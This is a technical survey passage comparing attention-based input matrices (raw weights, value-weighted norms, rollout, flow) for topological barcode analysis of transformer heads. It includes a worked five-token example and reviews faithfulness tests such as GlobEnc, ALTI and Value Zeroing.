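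Their theorem is about infinitely deep models, and its guarantee at realistic depths is weak. It bounds the weight on token j by exp(−(j − 1)εΣλₜ), where ε is the smallest attention weight any allowed pair can have. For 128 tokens, ε can't exceed 1/128, so with 32 layers of half-and-half mixing, the bound for the second token is at least 0.88. The sink calculation above gives a far stronger result because it relies on much stronger assumptions about the attention.

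### Different texts, similar maps

Even if the rows are identical within each text, v could change from text to text, and the graph could change with it. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* that v changes little in practice. They plotted rollout matrices for different texts in a range of language models. For each model, the plots looked much the same, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens the text.

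They also split rollout by how many times a route passes through attention. In a model with N layers, each route takes either the attention step or the residual connection in every layer, which makes 2ᴺ patterns. The first-order part covers routes that use attention once, and equals the plain average of the attention matrices over all layers. The second-order part covers routes that use it twice, and so on. Sinks were weakest in the first-order part and grew stronger in higher orders.

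Liang and colleagues compared these parts by training an image classifier on matrices from some models to recognise which text a matrix came from, then testing it on matrices from another model. With Qwen2-1.5B as the test model, accuracy was 27.9% for full rollout and 52.6%, 67.1% and 76.5% for the first-, second- and third-order parts. With ELECTRA-base, a relative of BERT, it was 13.6% for full rollout and 95.2%, 76.3% and 58.1% for the three parts. A low score could mean that different texts have similar matrices or that different models produce different matrices for the same text, and the test doesn't separate the two. Combined with the plots, the results still suggest that full rollout loses much of what distinguishes one text from another.

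This is partly because rollout's half-and-half mixing gives each of the 2ᴺ patterns equal weight. With 12 layers there are 4,096 patterns, of which 12 use attention once, 66 use it twice and 220 use it three times. The three parts that distinguished texts best therefore supply only 7% of the weight in each row. Most of the rest comes from routes with five or more attention steps, where more averaging and drift have accumulated. A topological study could use one of the low-order parts as its input matrix, although the first-order part is just an average of raw attention weights.

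### Bottlenecks instead of products

A route with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a route with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 both have a product of 0.09, so rollout treats them as equal. Flow favours the second because its capacity, the smallest weight along the route, is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

The difference between rollout and flow grows with depth because rollout multiplies the weights along a route, while in flow a route's capacity is its smallest weight. The residual route from an input token to its own position has a weight of at least 0.5 in every layer. After 12 layers, the product along this route may be as small as 0.00024, but its capacity is still at least 0.5. Rollout therefore tends to lose the link between a position and its original word, while flow keeps it. However, this link lies on the diagonal, which the attention graph ignores.

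Flow has a different problem, which is that it can saturate. Suppose every token in an encoder spreads its attention evenly over all n tokens. The total capacity leaving any node is 1, and by the fourth layer there are enough routes to carry the full unit of flow between any two tokens. Every entry of F is then 1, every distance is 0, and the whole graph connects at the start of the filtration. For the same attention pattern in a 12-layer model with 128 tokens, rollout would give every pair a weight of about 0.008 and a distance of 0.992. The two methods put the pattern at opposite ends of the distance scale, and neither barcode has any structure.

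Real attention is less even, but a related limit applies. The flow into input token j can't exceed the capacity of the edges that reach it in the first layer, which is ½ + cⱼ/2, where cⱼ is the total attention that j receives there. This limit is the same whichever position the flow starts from. If the layers above have enough capacity for the flow to reach it, every row of F is the same, and taking the larger weight again gives a barcode with one number. How close trained models come to this is an empirical question. In the small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, flow spread its weight over a set of important tokens without sharp distinctions between them, which is consistent with partial saturation.

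No published topological study appears to have used attention flow as its input matrix, and computing time may be one reason. Metzger and colleagues needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer to find the flows into one position of GPT-2 for a sentence of roughly a dozen tokens. If the time grows with the fourth power of the length, a 128-token text would take thousands of times as long. They suggest merging layers or grouping tokens to save time, but grouping tokens would change the graph's nodes and therefore its barcode.

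### Flow in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods only on encoders. They expected both to be biased towards early tokens in a decoder and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow to decoders and tried to correct its bias toward early tokens. If every allowed edge has the same capacity c and there are two or more layers, the flow from input token m to position p is c(p − m + 1), because it can pass through any position from m to p. At position 20, the first token therefore has 20 times the flow of the 20th, although no attention weight favours it. A correction would have to divide by p − m + 1. The input token's position cancels out of the divisor that Metzger and colleagues give, so dividing by it scales all input tokens for a given prediction equally and leaves the bias in place.

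In their experiments with GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, the first token always contributed most to the flow. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short Reddit comments. The number of routes and the attention sink are more likely causes, since both also apply to GPT-2. A strong first token forces the rollout graph into a star but not the flow graph, because the entries in a row of F needn't sum to one and other connections can be just as strong.

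Researchers have also used attention flow in translation models, which have both an encoder and a decoder. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) computed the flow from decoder layers to the source words to find out why translations sometimes drop a "not". They found no shortage of information from the negation words that could explain the errors. The fault may lie elsewhere in the model, or flow through attention weights may be too crude a measure to detect it.

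### Flow as a Shapley value

The main theoretical argument for flow comes from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, the Shapley value divides it according to how much each player adds on average, over all the orders in which they could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treat the tokens in one layer as players and the total flow through the network as the payoff. They argue that each token's outgoing flow is then its Shapley value, and that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values. This would give flow some attractive properties, such as equal scores for two tokens that always add the same amount.

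The proof assumes that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others in its layer. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which tokens A and B can each send 0.5 to a third node, but that node can pass on only 0.5 in total. The total flow is 0.5 whether one token sends or both do, so each token has a Shapley value of 0.25. Yet a maximum-flow algorithm may send 0.5 from A and nothing from B.

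Metzger and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values trivially. The same definition would make any list of scores Shapley values, including raw attention weights and rollout, so the claim that those can't be Shapley values depends on the payoff that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose. They also note that total flow reflects the model's confidence rather than whether its prediction is correct. Being a Shapley value is therefore a weak reason to prefer flow as an input matrix.

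Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, trace the difficulty to the fact that different assignments of flow to edges can reach the same maximum total, which they report happens often in practice. They add a penalty that makes the solution unique and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. They developed the method only for encoders.

Whether attention flow gives a well-defined barcode depends on how the analyst builds the matrix. The maximum flow between a position and an input token is a single number, even if many routings achieve it, so a matrix of these pairwise values has a definite barcode. If the analyst instead computes one flow for the whole network and takes the weights from its edges, two correct programs could produce different barcodes for the same text because they may choose different routings.

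## How each matrix changes the order of edges, with a worked example

The order of the weights in an attention matrix determines the order in which edges enter the filtration, and therefore which edges form the spanning tree and which close or fill a loop. Given that order, the sizes of the weights determine only the lengths of the bars in the barcode. A different input matrix may change both the order and the sizes, or only the sizes.

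### Changes that preserve the order

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every edge weight, such as multiplying by a positive constant, leaves the order of the edges unchanged. Each bar then starts and ends with the same edges as before, though at different distances. The list of each bar's starting and ending edges, without the lengths, is called the combinatorial barcode.

Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) used this property in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations* to test whether correlations between 88 neurons in the rat hippocampus reflected distances in space. They expected correlation to fall with distance but didn't know the formula, so they used only the order of the correlations. Eigenvalues would have been riskier, because applying an increasing function to the entries of a purely random matrix can make its eigenvalues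 look structured.

Conversely, Curto, Giusti and Itskov (2015) prove in *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices* that if two symmetric matrices have their off-diagonal entries in the same order, some strictly increasing function turns one into the other. If one pair of edges swaps places, no such function exists. Value weighting usually swaps some pairs, and rollout can too, but a swap affects the combinatorial barcode only if it involves edges that start or end a bar.

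### A limit on how far bars can move

The other general result, proved in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer, 2007), is that small changes in a function cause only small changes in its barcode. More precisely, the bottleneck distance between the old and new barcodes is never greater than the largest change in the function. To calculate this distance, we pair bars from one barcode with bars from the other, and may leave some unpaired. The value of a pair is the difference between the two starting points or the two end points, whichever is larger, and the value of an unpaired bar is half its length. The score of a whole pairing is the largest of these values, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest score of any pairing.

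For an attention graph, the function is the table of distances between tokens. If no distance changes by more than ε, every edge or triangle in one filtration at distance t is in the other by t + ε. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) give a short proof of this kind for the Vietoris–Rips complex in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. They state it for true distances, but Turner (2016) points out in *Rips filtrations for quasi-metric spaces and asymmetric functions with stability results* that such arguments need only a symmetric function, so the theorem also covers attention graphs.

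The theorem is of little use when a sink's edges shrink. If all distances lie between 0 and 1, no finite bar is longer than 1. Leaving every finite bar unpaired then gives a matching with a value of at most 0.5, so the bottleneck distance can't exceed 0.5 for any pair of matrices. If value weighting shrinks a single sink edge from 0.8 to 0.08 and every other weight stays the same, the theorem's limit is 0.72, which adds no information because it is above 0.5.

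### One head and four matrices

The following made-up head has five tokens and a causal mask, and its first token is a sink.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Token 4 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 | |
| Token 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Token 1's transformed value vector has length 0.1, and the others have length 1. For rollout and flow, suppose the model has two layers, each containing only this head.

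Averaging token 3's row with the same row of the identity matrix gives 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55. Its rollout weight on token 1 is therefore 0.35 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.5825. Flow uses the smaller number on each route instead of the product, which gives 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.8. Each edge weight below is the larger weight for that pair.

| Edge | Raw | Value-weighted norm | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
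| 1–2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1–3 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.5825 | 0.80 |
| 1–4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.516 | 0.71 |
| 1–5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4585 | 0.71 |
| 2–3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| 3–4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.20 |
| 4–5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.20 |
| 2–5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| 2–4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0219 | 0.12 |
| 3–5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0209 | 0.12 |

Subtracting each weight from 1 and filling in triangles gives these barcodes:

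| Matrix | H0 bars end at | Spanning tree | Loop | Loop if we delete token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | star around token 1 | none | 0.8 to 0.98 |
| Value-weighted norm | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.92 | chain through tokens 2–5, with token 1 attached last | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 to 0.98 |
| Rollout | 0.36, 0.4175, 0.484, 0.5415 | star around token 1 | none | 0.887 to 0.978 |
| Flow | 0.2, 0.2, 0.29, 0.29 | star around token 1 | none | 0.8 to 0.88 |

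Tokens 2 to 5 form a ring with strong sides and weak diagonals. In the raw graph, token 1 connects to all four before the ring closes, so the ring is filled as soon as it forms. Value weighting makes token 1's edges enter after the ring's sides, so the ring stays unfilled until the last of token 1's edges enters at 0.95.

Rollout and flow create or break some ties but never reverse the order of two edges with different raw weights, so both keep the star. They affect the loop among the other tokens differently. Flow raises the weak diagonals from 0.02 to 0.12 because tokens 4 and 2 are also linked through token 3, so without token 1 the loop would persist less than half as long as in the raw graph.

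The loop appears for any sink vector shorter than 0.4, not only one of length 0.1. If token 1's vector has length λ, its weakest edge has weight 0.5λ, and the ring stays open for a while when this is below 0.2. The ratios of 0.05 to 0.30 that Mudarisov and colleagues measured would give loops of length 0.175 to 0.05 in this example. The loop also depends on tokens 2 to 5 forming a ring. If they formed a chain, shrinking the sink vector would change the tree but produce no loop.

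The example also favours rollout. Both layers have the same attention pattern and a single head, so rollout has no conflicting patterns to average. In a real model, rollout could reverse the order of many edges.

The bottleneck distance between the H0 barcodes for raw weights and norms is 0.42. The best pairing matches the bar ending at 0.5 with the one ending at 0.92, a difference of 0.42, and leaves the other bars unpaired, each contributing a distance of at most 0.4. For raw weights and rollout, the largest change in any edge and the H0 bottleneck distance are both 0.16, so the theorem's bound is exact here.

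The features that classifiers use can change by more than a small bottleneck distance suggests. The mean H0 bar length is 0.35 with raw weights and 0.83 with norms. The difference of 0.48 is larger than the bottleneck distance because the mean includes all the bars that the pairing left out.

### Bars measured on different scales

The norms in this example are all below 1, but real norms usually need rescaling, often by dividing each matrix by its largest off-diagonal weight before subtracting the weights from 1. This rescaling doesn't change the tree or loops of any matrix.

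| Matrix | Divide by | H0 bars end at | Mean before rescaling | Mean after rescaling | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.8 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.19 | none |
| Value-weighted norm | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0, 0.090, 0.194, 0.284 | 0.45 | 0.14 | none |
| Flow | 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.113, 0.113 | 0.25 | 0.06 | none |

The loop in the norm graph is now five times as long, although the head hasn't changed. Before rescaling, the norm graph's H0 bars were much longer on average than the raw graph's, and now they are slightly shorter. Rescaling only the norms would mean comparing 0.15 with 0.35, which greatly exaggerates the difference. Bar lengths from two matrices are comparable only if both matrices are scaled by the same convention, and even then the result may depend on which convention is used.

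Some programs also omit bars of length zero. The norm graph would then have one finite H0 bar instead of four, and the mean bar length would be 0.6 instead of 0.15.

Dividing each matrix by its own maximum is also a problem because the divisor differs from text to text. One constant for each head, such as a high percentile of its weights on the training texts, would be safer. A new text may contain a few larger weights, which the analyst can cap at the constant.

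The distance can also be −log w instead of 1 − w. Multiplying a matrix by a constant then shifts all its distances by the same amount, so the lengths of the loops' bars don't change. The bar for the loop in the norm graph has length log(0.2/0.05), or about 1.39 with natural logarithms, before and after rescaling. The ends of the H0 bars still shift, and pairs with zero weight are infinitely far apart.

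### Normalised rows, ranks and thresholds

Analysts might rescale each row of the norm matrix to sum to one, as in an attention matrix. This preserves the order of edges within a row but can change it between rows. In the example, the rows for tokens 2 to 5 sum to 0.28, 0.37, 0.46 and 0.55. After rescaling, the H0 bars end at 0.46, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71, and the loop runs from 0.64 to 0.91.

These numbers include each token's contribution to itself. If the analyst removes the diagonal before normalising, token 2 has only one other token to attend to, so edge 1–2 gets a weight of 1 and enters the filtration first. Previously it was the fifth-strongest edge, at a tenth of its raw weight. In any causal head, the edge between the first two tokens gets a weight of 1 in this way, however little the second token receives from the first. Row normalisation also removes differences in how much tokens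 receive in total, which value weighting is partly meant to measure.

Rank-based filtrations avoid the question of scale by using only the order of the weights. Giusti and colleagues, for example, track loops as the share of possible edges included in the graph grows. The example here has ten possible edges. When tied edges enter together, the H0 bars for both raw weights and rollout end at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. For norms, they end at 40%, 40%, 40% and 50%, and a loop lasts from 40% to 80%. In this example, then, rollout changed only the sizes of the weights, while value weighting changed their order.

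Ranks, however, treat tiny differences like large ones. When rollout has made the rows of a deep model's matrix nearly identical, a rank-based filtration would still spread the edges over the full range, although their order might be mostly noise. Giusti and colleagues acknowledge that individual graphs in the sequence may be sensitive to noise, and they rely on the overall curve of loop counts, which they found much more reliable for random matrices. The stability theorem doesn't help here, because a very small change in two nearly equal weights can swap their ranks.

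Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because they depend entirely on scale. Suppose we keep edges with a weight of at least 0.15:

| Matrix | Edges | Components | Cycles in the plain graph | Loops with triangles filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-weighted norm | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollout | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The norm and rollout graphs each have four edges but share none, since the norm graph is the ring and the rollout graph is the star. If we lower the threshold to 0.1, the rollout graph gains the four sides of the ring and goes from no cycles to four. A threshold that works for raw weights has no special meaning for another matrix, so the graphs are easier to compare if we keep a fixed share of the edges. With the strongest 40%, the raw, rollout and flow graphs are all stars and the norm graph is a ring.

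### The larger weight or the average

In a causal head, one of the two weights for each pair is zero in all four matrices, so the average is half the larger weight. Switching between the larger weight and the average is another change of scale. With averages, the raw H0 bars in the example end at 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75, and the loop in the norm graph shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075, but the trees and loops contain the same edges. Taking the smaller weight or the product would make every edge weight zero and leave no structure.

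In BERT, the attention weights between two tokens can be positive in both directions, so the choice between the larger weight and the average can affect the order of edges. Suppose a token gives the separator 0.6 of its attention and the separator gives the token 0.1. The larger raw weight is 0.6 and the average is 0.35. If the separator's vector has length 0.1 and the token's has length 1, the norm is 0.06 for what the separator sends to the token and 0.1 for what it receives. The larger norm therefore measures what the separator receives, while the average, 0.08, combines both directions. As a result, the graph may still have a moderately strong edge to a sink that sends almost nothing.

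Value weighting can also reveal changes that averaging the raw weights would hide. AlMarri's circular attention pattern left those averages unchanged because each pair gained in one direction what it lost in the other. After value weighting, the gain and loss cancel exactly only when the two tokens' vectors have equal length. If token B's vector is twice as long as token A's, adding 0.2 to A's attention to B and subtracting 0.2 from B's attention to A raises the average of the two weighted norms by 0.1, in units of the length of A's vector.

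In deep encoders, the average is the better choice for both rollout and flow because it preserves more information when the rows are nearly identical.

Turner treats the larger value, the smaller value and the average as members of one family, a × minimum + (1 − a) × maximum, with a between 0 and 1. Symmetrising two matrices with any one member of this family cannot increase the largest difference between them. The limit from the stability theorem, calculated once from the directed matrices, therefore holds for every a. Turner also calls symmetrisation "somewhat crude" because it often makes different matrices look more alike.

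Perez and Reinauer tested how much the choice matters for BERT. With a model trained for ten epochs, their classifier's Matthews correlation on CoLA was 0.585 for the larger weight, 0.579 for the smaller, 0.586 for the average and 0.552 for the product. They conclude that the choice isn't crucial. That seems fair for the first three, but the product scored only 0.120 on a set of film reviews, where the others scored 0.801 to 0.809. Tuning the classifier on the reviews raised the product's score to 0.552, which was still far below the others.

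The product may have scored poorly because of its scale. The product of two weights of 0.1 is 0.01, so in long texts most distances would be very close to 1, and the small barcode images that the classifier takes as input might not separate them. The square root of the product, which was not among the four functions tested, keeps the same order of edges but spreads the distances out. If it scored as well as the average, scale rather than order would explain the poor result.

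### What symmetric measures can't distinguish

In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove a related limit on measures based on eigenvalues and singular values. They divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of the total attention that the column's token receives. Their theorem covers any measure calculated from the singular values of the resulting matrix, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part (the average of the matrix and its transpose). Such a measure has the same value for that matrix and its transpose, so it can't show which way attention runs.

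The smallest example from Dahlem and colleagues has two tokens. In one matrix the second token attends to the first, and in the other the first attends to the second. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0. Dahlem and colleagues emphasise that these measures may still detect how asymmetric a matrix is, but not which direction it favours.

Barcodes have the same limit as singular values, but for a simpler reason. The larger, smaller or average of a pair's two weights is the same whichever token comes first, so a matrix and its transpose produce the same graph. *A functorial Dowker theorem and persistent homology of asymmetric networks* (Chowdhury and Mémoli, 2016) makes this point about Vietoris–Rips barcodes of directed networks in general. In BERT, a head that gives 0.9 of each token's attention to the next token has the same barcode as one that gives 0.9 to the previous token. Value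 weighting barely helps, because it multiplies the first head's edges by the vector lengths of every token except the first, and the second head's by those of every token except the last.

Losing the direction of attention doesn't matter in a causal head, but it isn't clear how much it matters for encoders. Perez and Reinauer tried a directed filtration on CoLA and scored 0.577, slightly below the 0.585 from using the larger weight, though they suspected that differences in the software had hurt the result.

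When Dahlem and colleagues added a measure of asymmetry to their hallucination classifiers, the AUC, adjusted for response length, rose by an average of only 0.012 over 15 combinations of model and dataset. They prove that this measure is the same for a matrix and its transpose, so the experiment doesn't test the value of direction, although they attribute one of the gains to information about direction.

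Their column normalisation seems minor, but it also changes the order of edges. In the five-token example, applying it to the raw weights shrinks the column of the sink, token 1, the most, because that token receives 3.6 of the 5 units of attention. The spanning tree changes from a star to the chain 2–1–3–4–5, but the graph still has no loop.

For directed networks, Chowdhury and Mémoli recommend Dowker complexes, which fill in a group of tokens when all of them attend strongly enough to some common token. They suggest that a loop in a Dowker barcode may indicate a directed cycle, but this reading would be wrong for a causal head, whose mask makes cycles between different tokens impossible. In the five-token example, the raw weights again produce no loop, since every token attends to the sink, but the norms produce one from 0.9 to 0.95.

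### Which features change with which choice

Here, "can change" means that the outcome depends on the head and the text.

| Feature | Whole matrix times a constant | Raw to norms | Raw to rollout or flow | Larger weight to average, causal head | Larger weight to average, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of finite H0 bars, counting those of length zero | same | same | same | same | same |
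| Sum and mean of H0 bars | changes | can change | can change | changes | can change |
| Edges in the spanning tree | same | can change, especially around a sink with a short vector | can change | same | can change |
| Whether a loop exists | same | can change, especially behind a sink with a short vector | can change | same | can change |
| Length of a loop, using 1 − w | changes | can change | can change | halves | can change |
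| Counts at a fixed weight | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Counts at a fixed share of edges | same | can change | can change | same | can change |

Averaging the two weights between each pair of tokens in a causal head, instead of taking the larger, changes a mean H0 bar length of d to (1 + d)/2, but a logistic regression trained on standardised features still gives the same predictions. Its predictions may change if it uses the H0 sum, which also gains a term that grows with the length of the text. Dividing each matrix by its own maximum is more likely to change predictions with either feature, because no fixed formula converts the old values into the new ones and the classifier can't undo the change.

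## Tests of which matrix best matches what the model uses

The same head can produce a star from its raw weights and a ring from its value-weighted norms, so it helps to know which matrix better reflects the model's computation. In BERT and related models, norms have usually scored higher than raw weights on faithfulness tests, while results for rollout depend heavily on how it handles the residual connection. In current decoder-only models, the tests give no stable ranking.

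### How the tests work

Each test starts from one prediction, for example that a film review is positive. The model makes this prediction from the vector at one position, which is the opening marker in a BERT classifier, the masked word when BERT fills a gap, or the last token in a decoder-only model. The test ranks the input tokens by their values in that position's row of the matrix, then compares the ranking with an independent measure of how much each token matters.

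| Test | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient correlation | Calculate how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each token | Tiny changes reveal what the model uses |
| Blank-out correlation | Replace one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and record the change in the prediction | Tokens matter separately |
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the top-ranked tokens and record the fall in the prediction's probability | The model reads damaged text in its usual way |
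| Sufficiency | Keep only the top-ranked tokens and record the same fall, which should be small | The same, with more damage |

Any of these assumptions can fail. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", blanking out either word may barely change the prediction, so both would seem unimportant. A sentence with half its words missing is unlike most training text. Different ways of calculating gradients also give considerably different results, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) questions using gradients as the standard for comparison.

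### Rollout and flow against raw weights

In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on 2,000 sentences, using their six-layer model of verb agreement. In the last layer, the rank correlation with blank-out scores was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively. Raw weights in the first layer correlated with blank-out scores at 0.69, almost as high as rollout's best. They did worst in the middle of the model, with a correlation of −0.11 in the third layer.

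The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model. In the last layer of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow on 100 sentences from film reviews.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the methods again in 2025, on encoders that classify reviews and news articles. They masked between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked tokens and averaged the resulting drop in the prediction's probability. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, with the largest gap on Yelp reviews (0.260 against 0.383). Flow did better than raw attention on four of the five. Their version of flow uses head-averaged weights as capacities without mixing in the identity matrix, so it differs slightly from the method Abnar and Zuidema proposed.

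### How much the residual connection carries

Rollout's poor results are likely due partly to its fixed half-and-half mixture. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended value-weighted norms to include the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it, which rescales each vector. They then calculated a mixing ratio, which is the length of what a token receives from all other tokens divided by the sum of that length and the length of what it keeps from itself.

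In BERT-base, the average ratio was 18.8%, whereas rollout assumes 48.6%. The ratio varied from 1.3% to 61.3% between tokens and layers, so no single constant would fit them all. If a token keeps 51.4% of its weight at its own position in each layer, as rollout assumes, 0.03% of the weight stays there through all 12 layers. If it keeps 81.2%, the measured average, about 8% stays. Rollout with the measured ratio should therefore keep the rows more distinct and make its barcode collapse less.

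*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that the ratio understates mixing because the vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. The criticism is fair for the ratio on its own, but it matters less for rollout, which accounts for earlier mixing by multiplying the layers' matrices together.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested rollout with measured contributions. For each layer, their GlobEnc matrix contains the length of the vector that token j contributes to token i after attention, the residual connection and both of the layer's normalisation steps. It leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network. They multiplied these matrices across the layers of BERT models trained for three tasks, and calculated rank correlations between the results and gradient scores.

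| Matrix multiplied across layers | Film reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Raw weights, half and half (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Raw weights, measured ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, half and half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
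| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Using norms and using a measured residual each improve the result a great deal. The third row isn't purely weight-based, because its mixing ratios come from GlobEnc. Adding only the first normalisation makes the result much worse, apparently because it has extreme learned weights in a few dimensions, which the second normalisation would largely cancel.

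The residual correction changes only the diagonal of the matrix, so it has no effect on a topological analysis of one layer unless the analyst rescales the rows afterwards. The film-review results are consistent with this. In the last layer alone, the correlation was 0.40 for norms, 0.41 for norms with the residual correction and 0.41 for GlobEnc. The three differed substantially only after multiplication across layers, when the correlations were 0.44, 0.73 and 0.77 respectively.

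### Distances and deletions instead of lengths

Norms ignore the direction of a contribution. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each contributed vector is to the attention block's output, including the residual connection and normalisation. They called the method ALTI. If y is the output for token i and tⱼ is token j's contribution, then token j's score is:

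cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tⱼ‖), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which is less influenced by extreme dimensions than Euclidean length is. For example, if three tokens contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the output is their sum, (3, 1), and their scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The third vector is as long as the second but scores 0 because it points away from the output.

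ALTI multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better) for BERT.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
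| Norms with residual and first normalisation | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.148 / 0.115 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Rollout again comes last. The version with only the first normalisation failed in the comparison with gradients, but here it beats rollout, and on verb agreement it also beats GlobEnc. The apparent importance of the second normalisation may therefore depend on the measure used for comparison.

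*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which measures how much token j contributes to token i. It sets token j's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes token i's vector at the end of the layer. The matrix entry is the cosine distance between token i's old and new vectors, so it also reflects the feed-forward network.

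The paper tested Value Zeroing on about 2,100 sentences in which one word determines the right form of another, as "pictures" determines "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before training on this task and 99% afterwards, so it must usually have relied on the determining word. Raw weights picked out that word less well than random scores did, norms were much better, and Value Zeroing was best. The rank correlations with blank-out scores, after multiplication across layers, were as follows:

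| Matrix | Before training on the task | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GlobEnc's score falls from above 0.7 in its own evaluation to about zero, and including the residual now makes the norms perform worse. Neither the use of deletion nor the task can fully explain this, since GlobEnc clearly beat rollout in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests on verb agreement. The choice of statistic may matter more. When only one word affects the prediction, the order of the other words is mostly noise, but a rank correlation counts all of them. This would also help explain why even the best score is only 0.31.

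Value Zeroing has an advantage in this test because it is itself a deletion method. However, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compared it with raw weights and norms in French speech recognition, and Value Zeroing again agreed best with what grammar predicts. In French, "livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a model must use a nearby word such as "les" to choose the spelling.

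### Current decoder-only models

The rankings from BERT don't fully carry over to decoder-only models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared the last layer's raw attention with Value Zeroing on Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, but didn't test rollout or value-weighted norms.

Huang and Chan first identified a flaw in two common metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These metrics use each token's score as its probability of being removed or kept, so methods with higher average scores remove or keep more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, raw attention 17 and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores therefore ranked best on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.052 for raw attention and 0.032 for Value Zeroing (higher is better).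 Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

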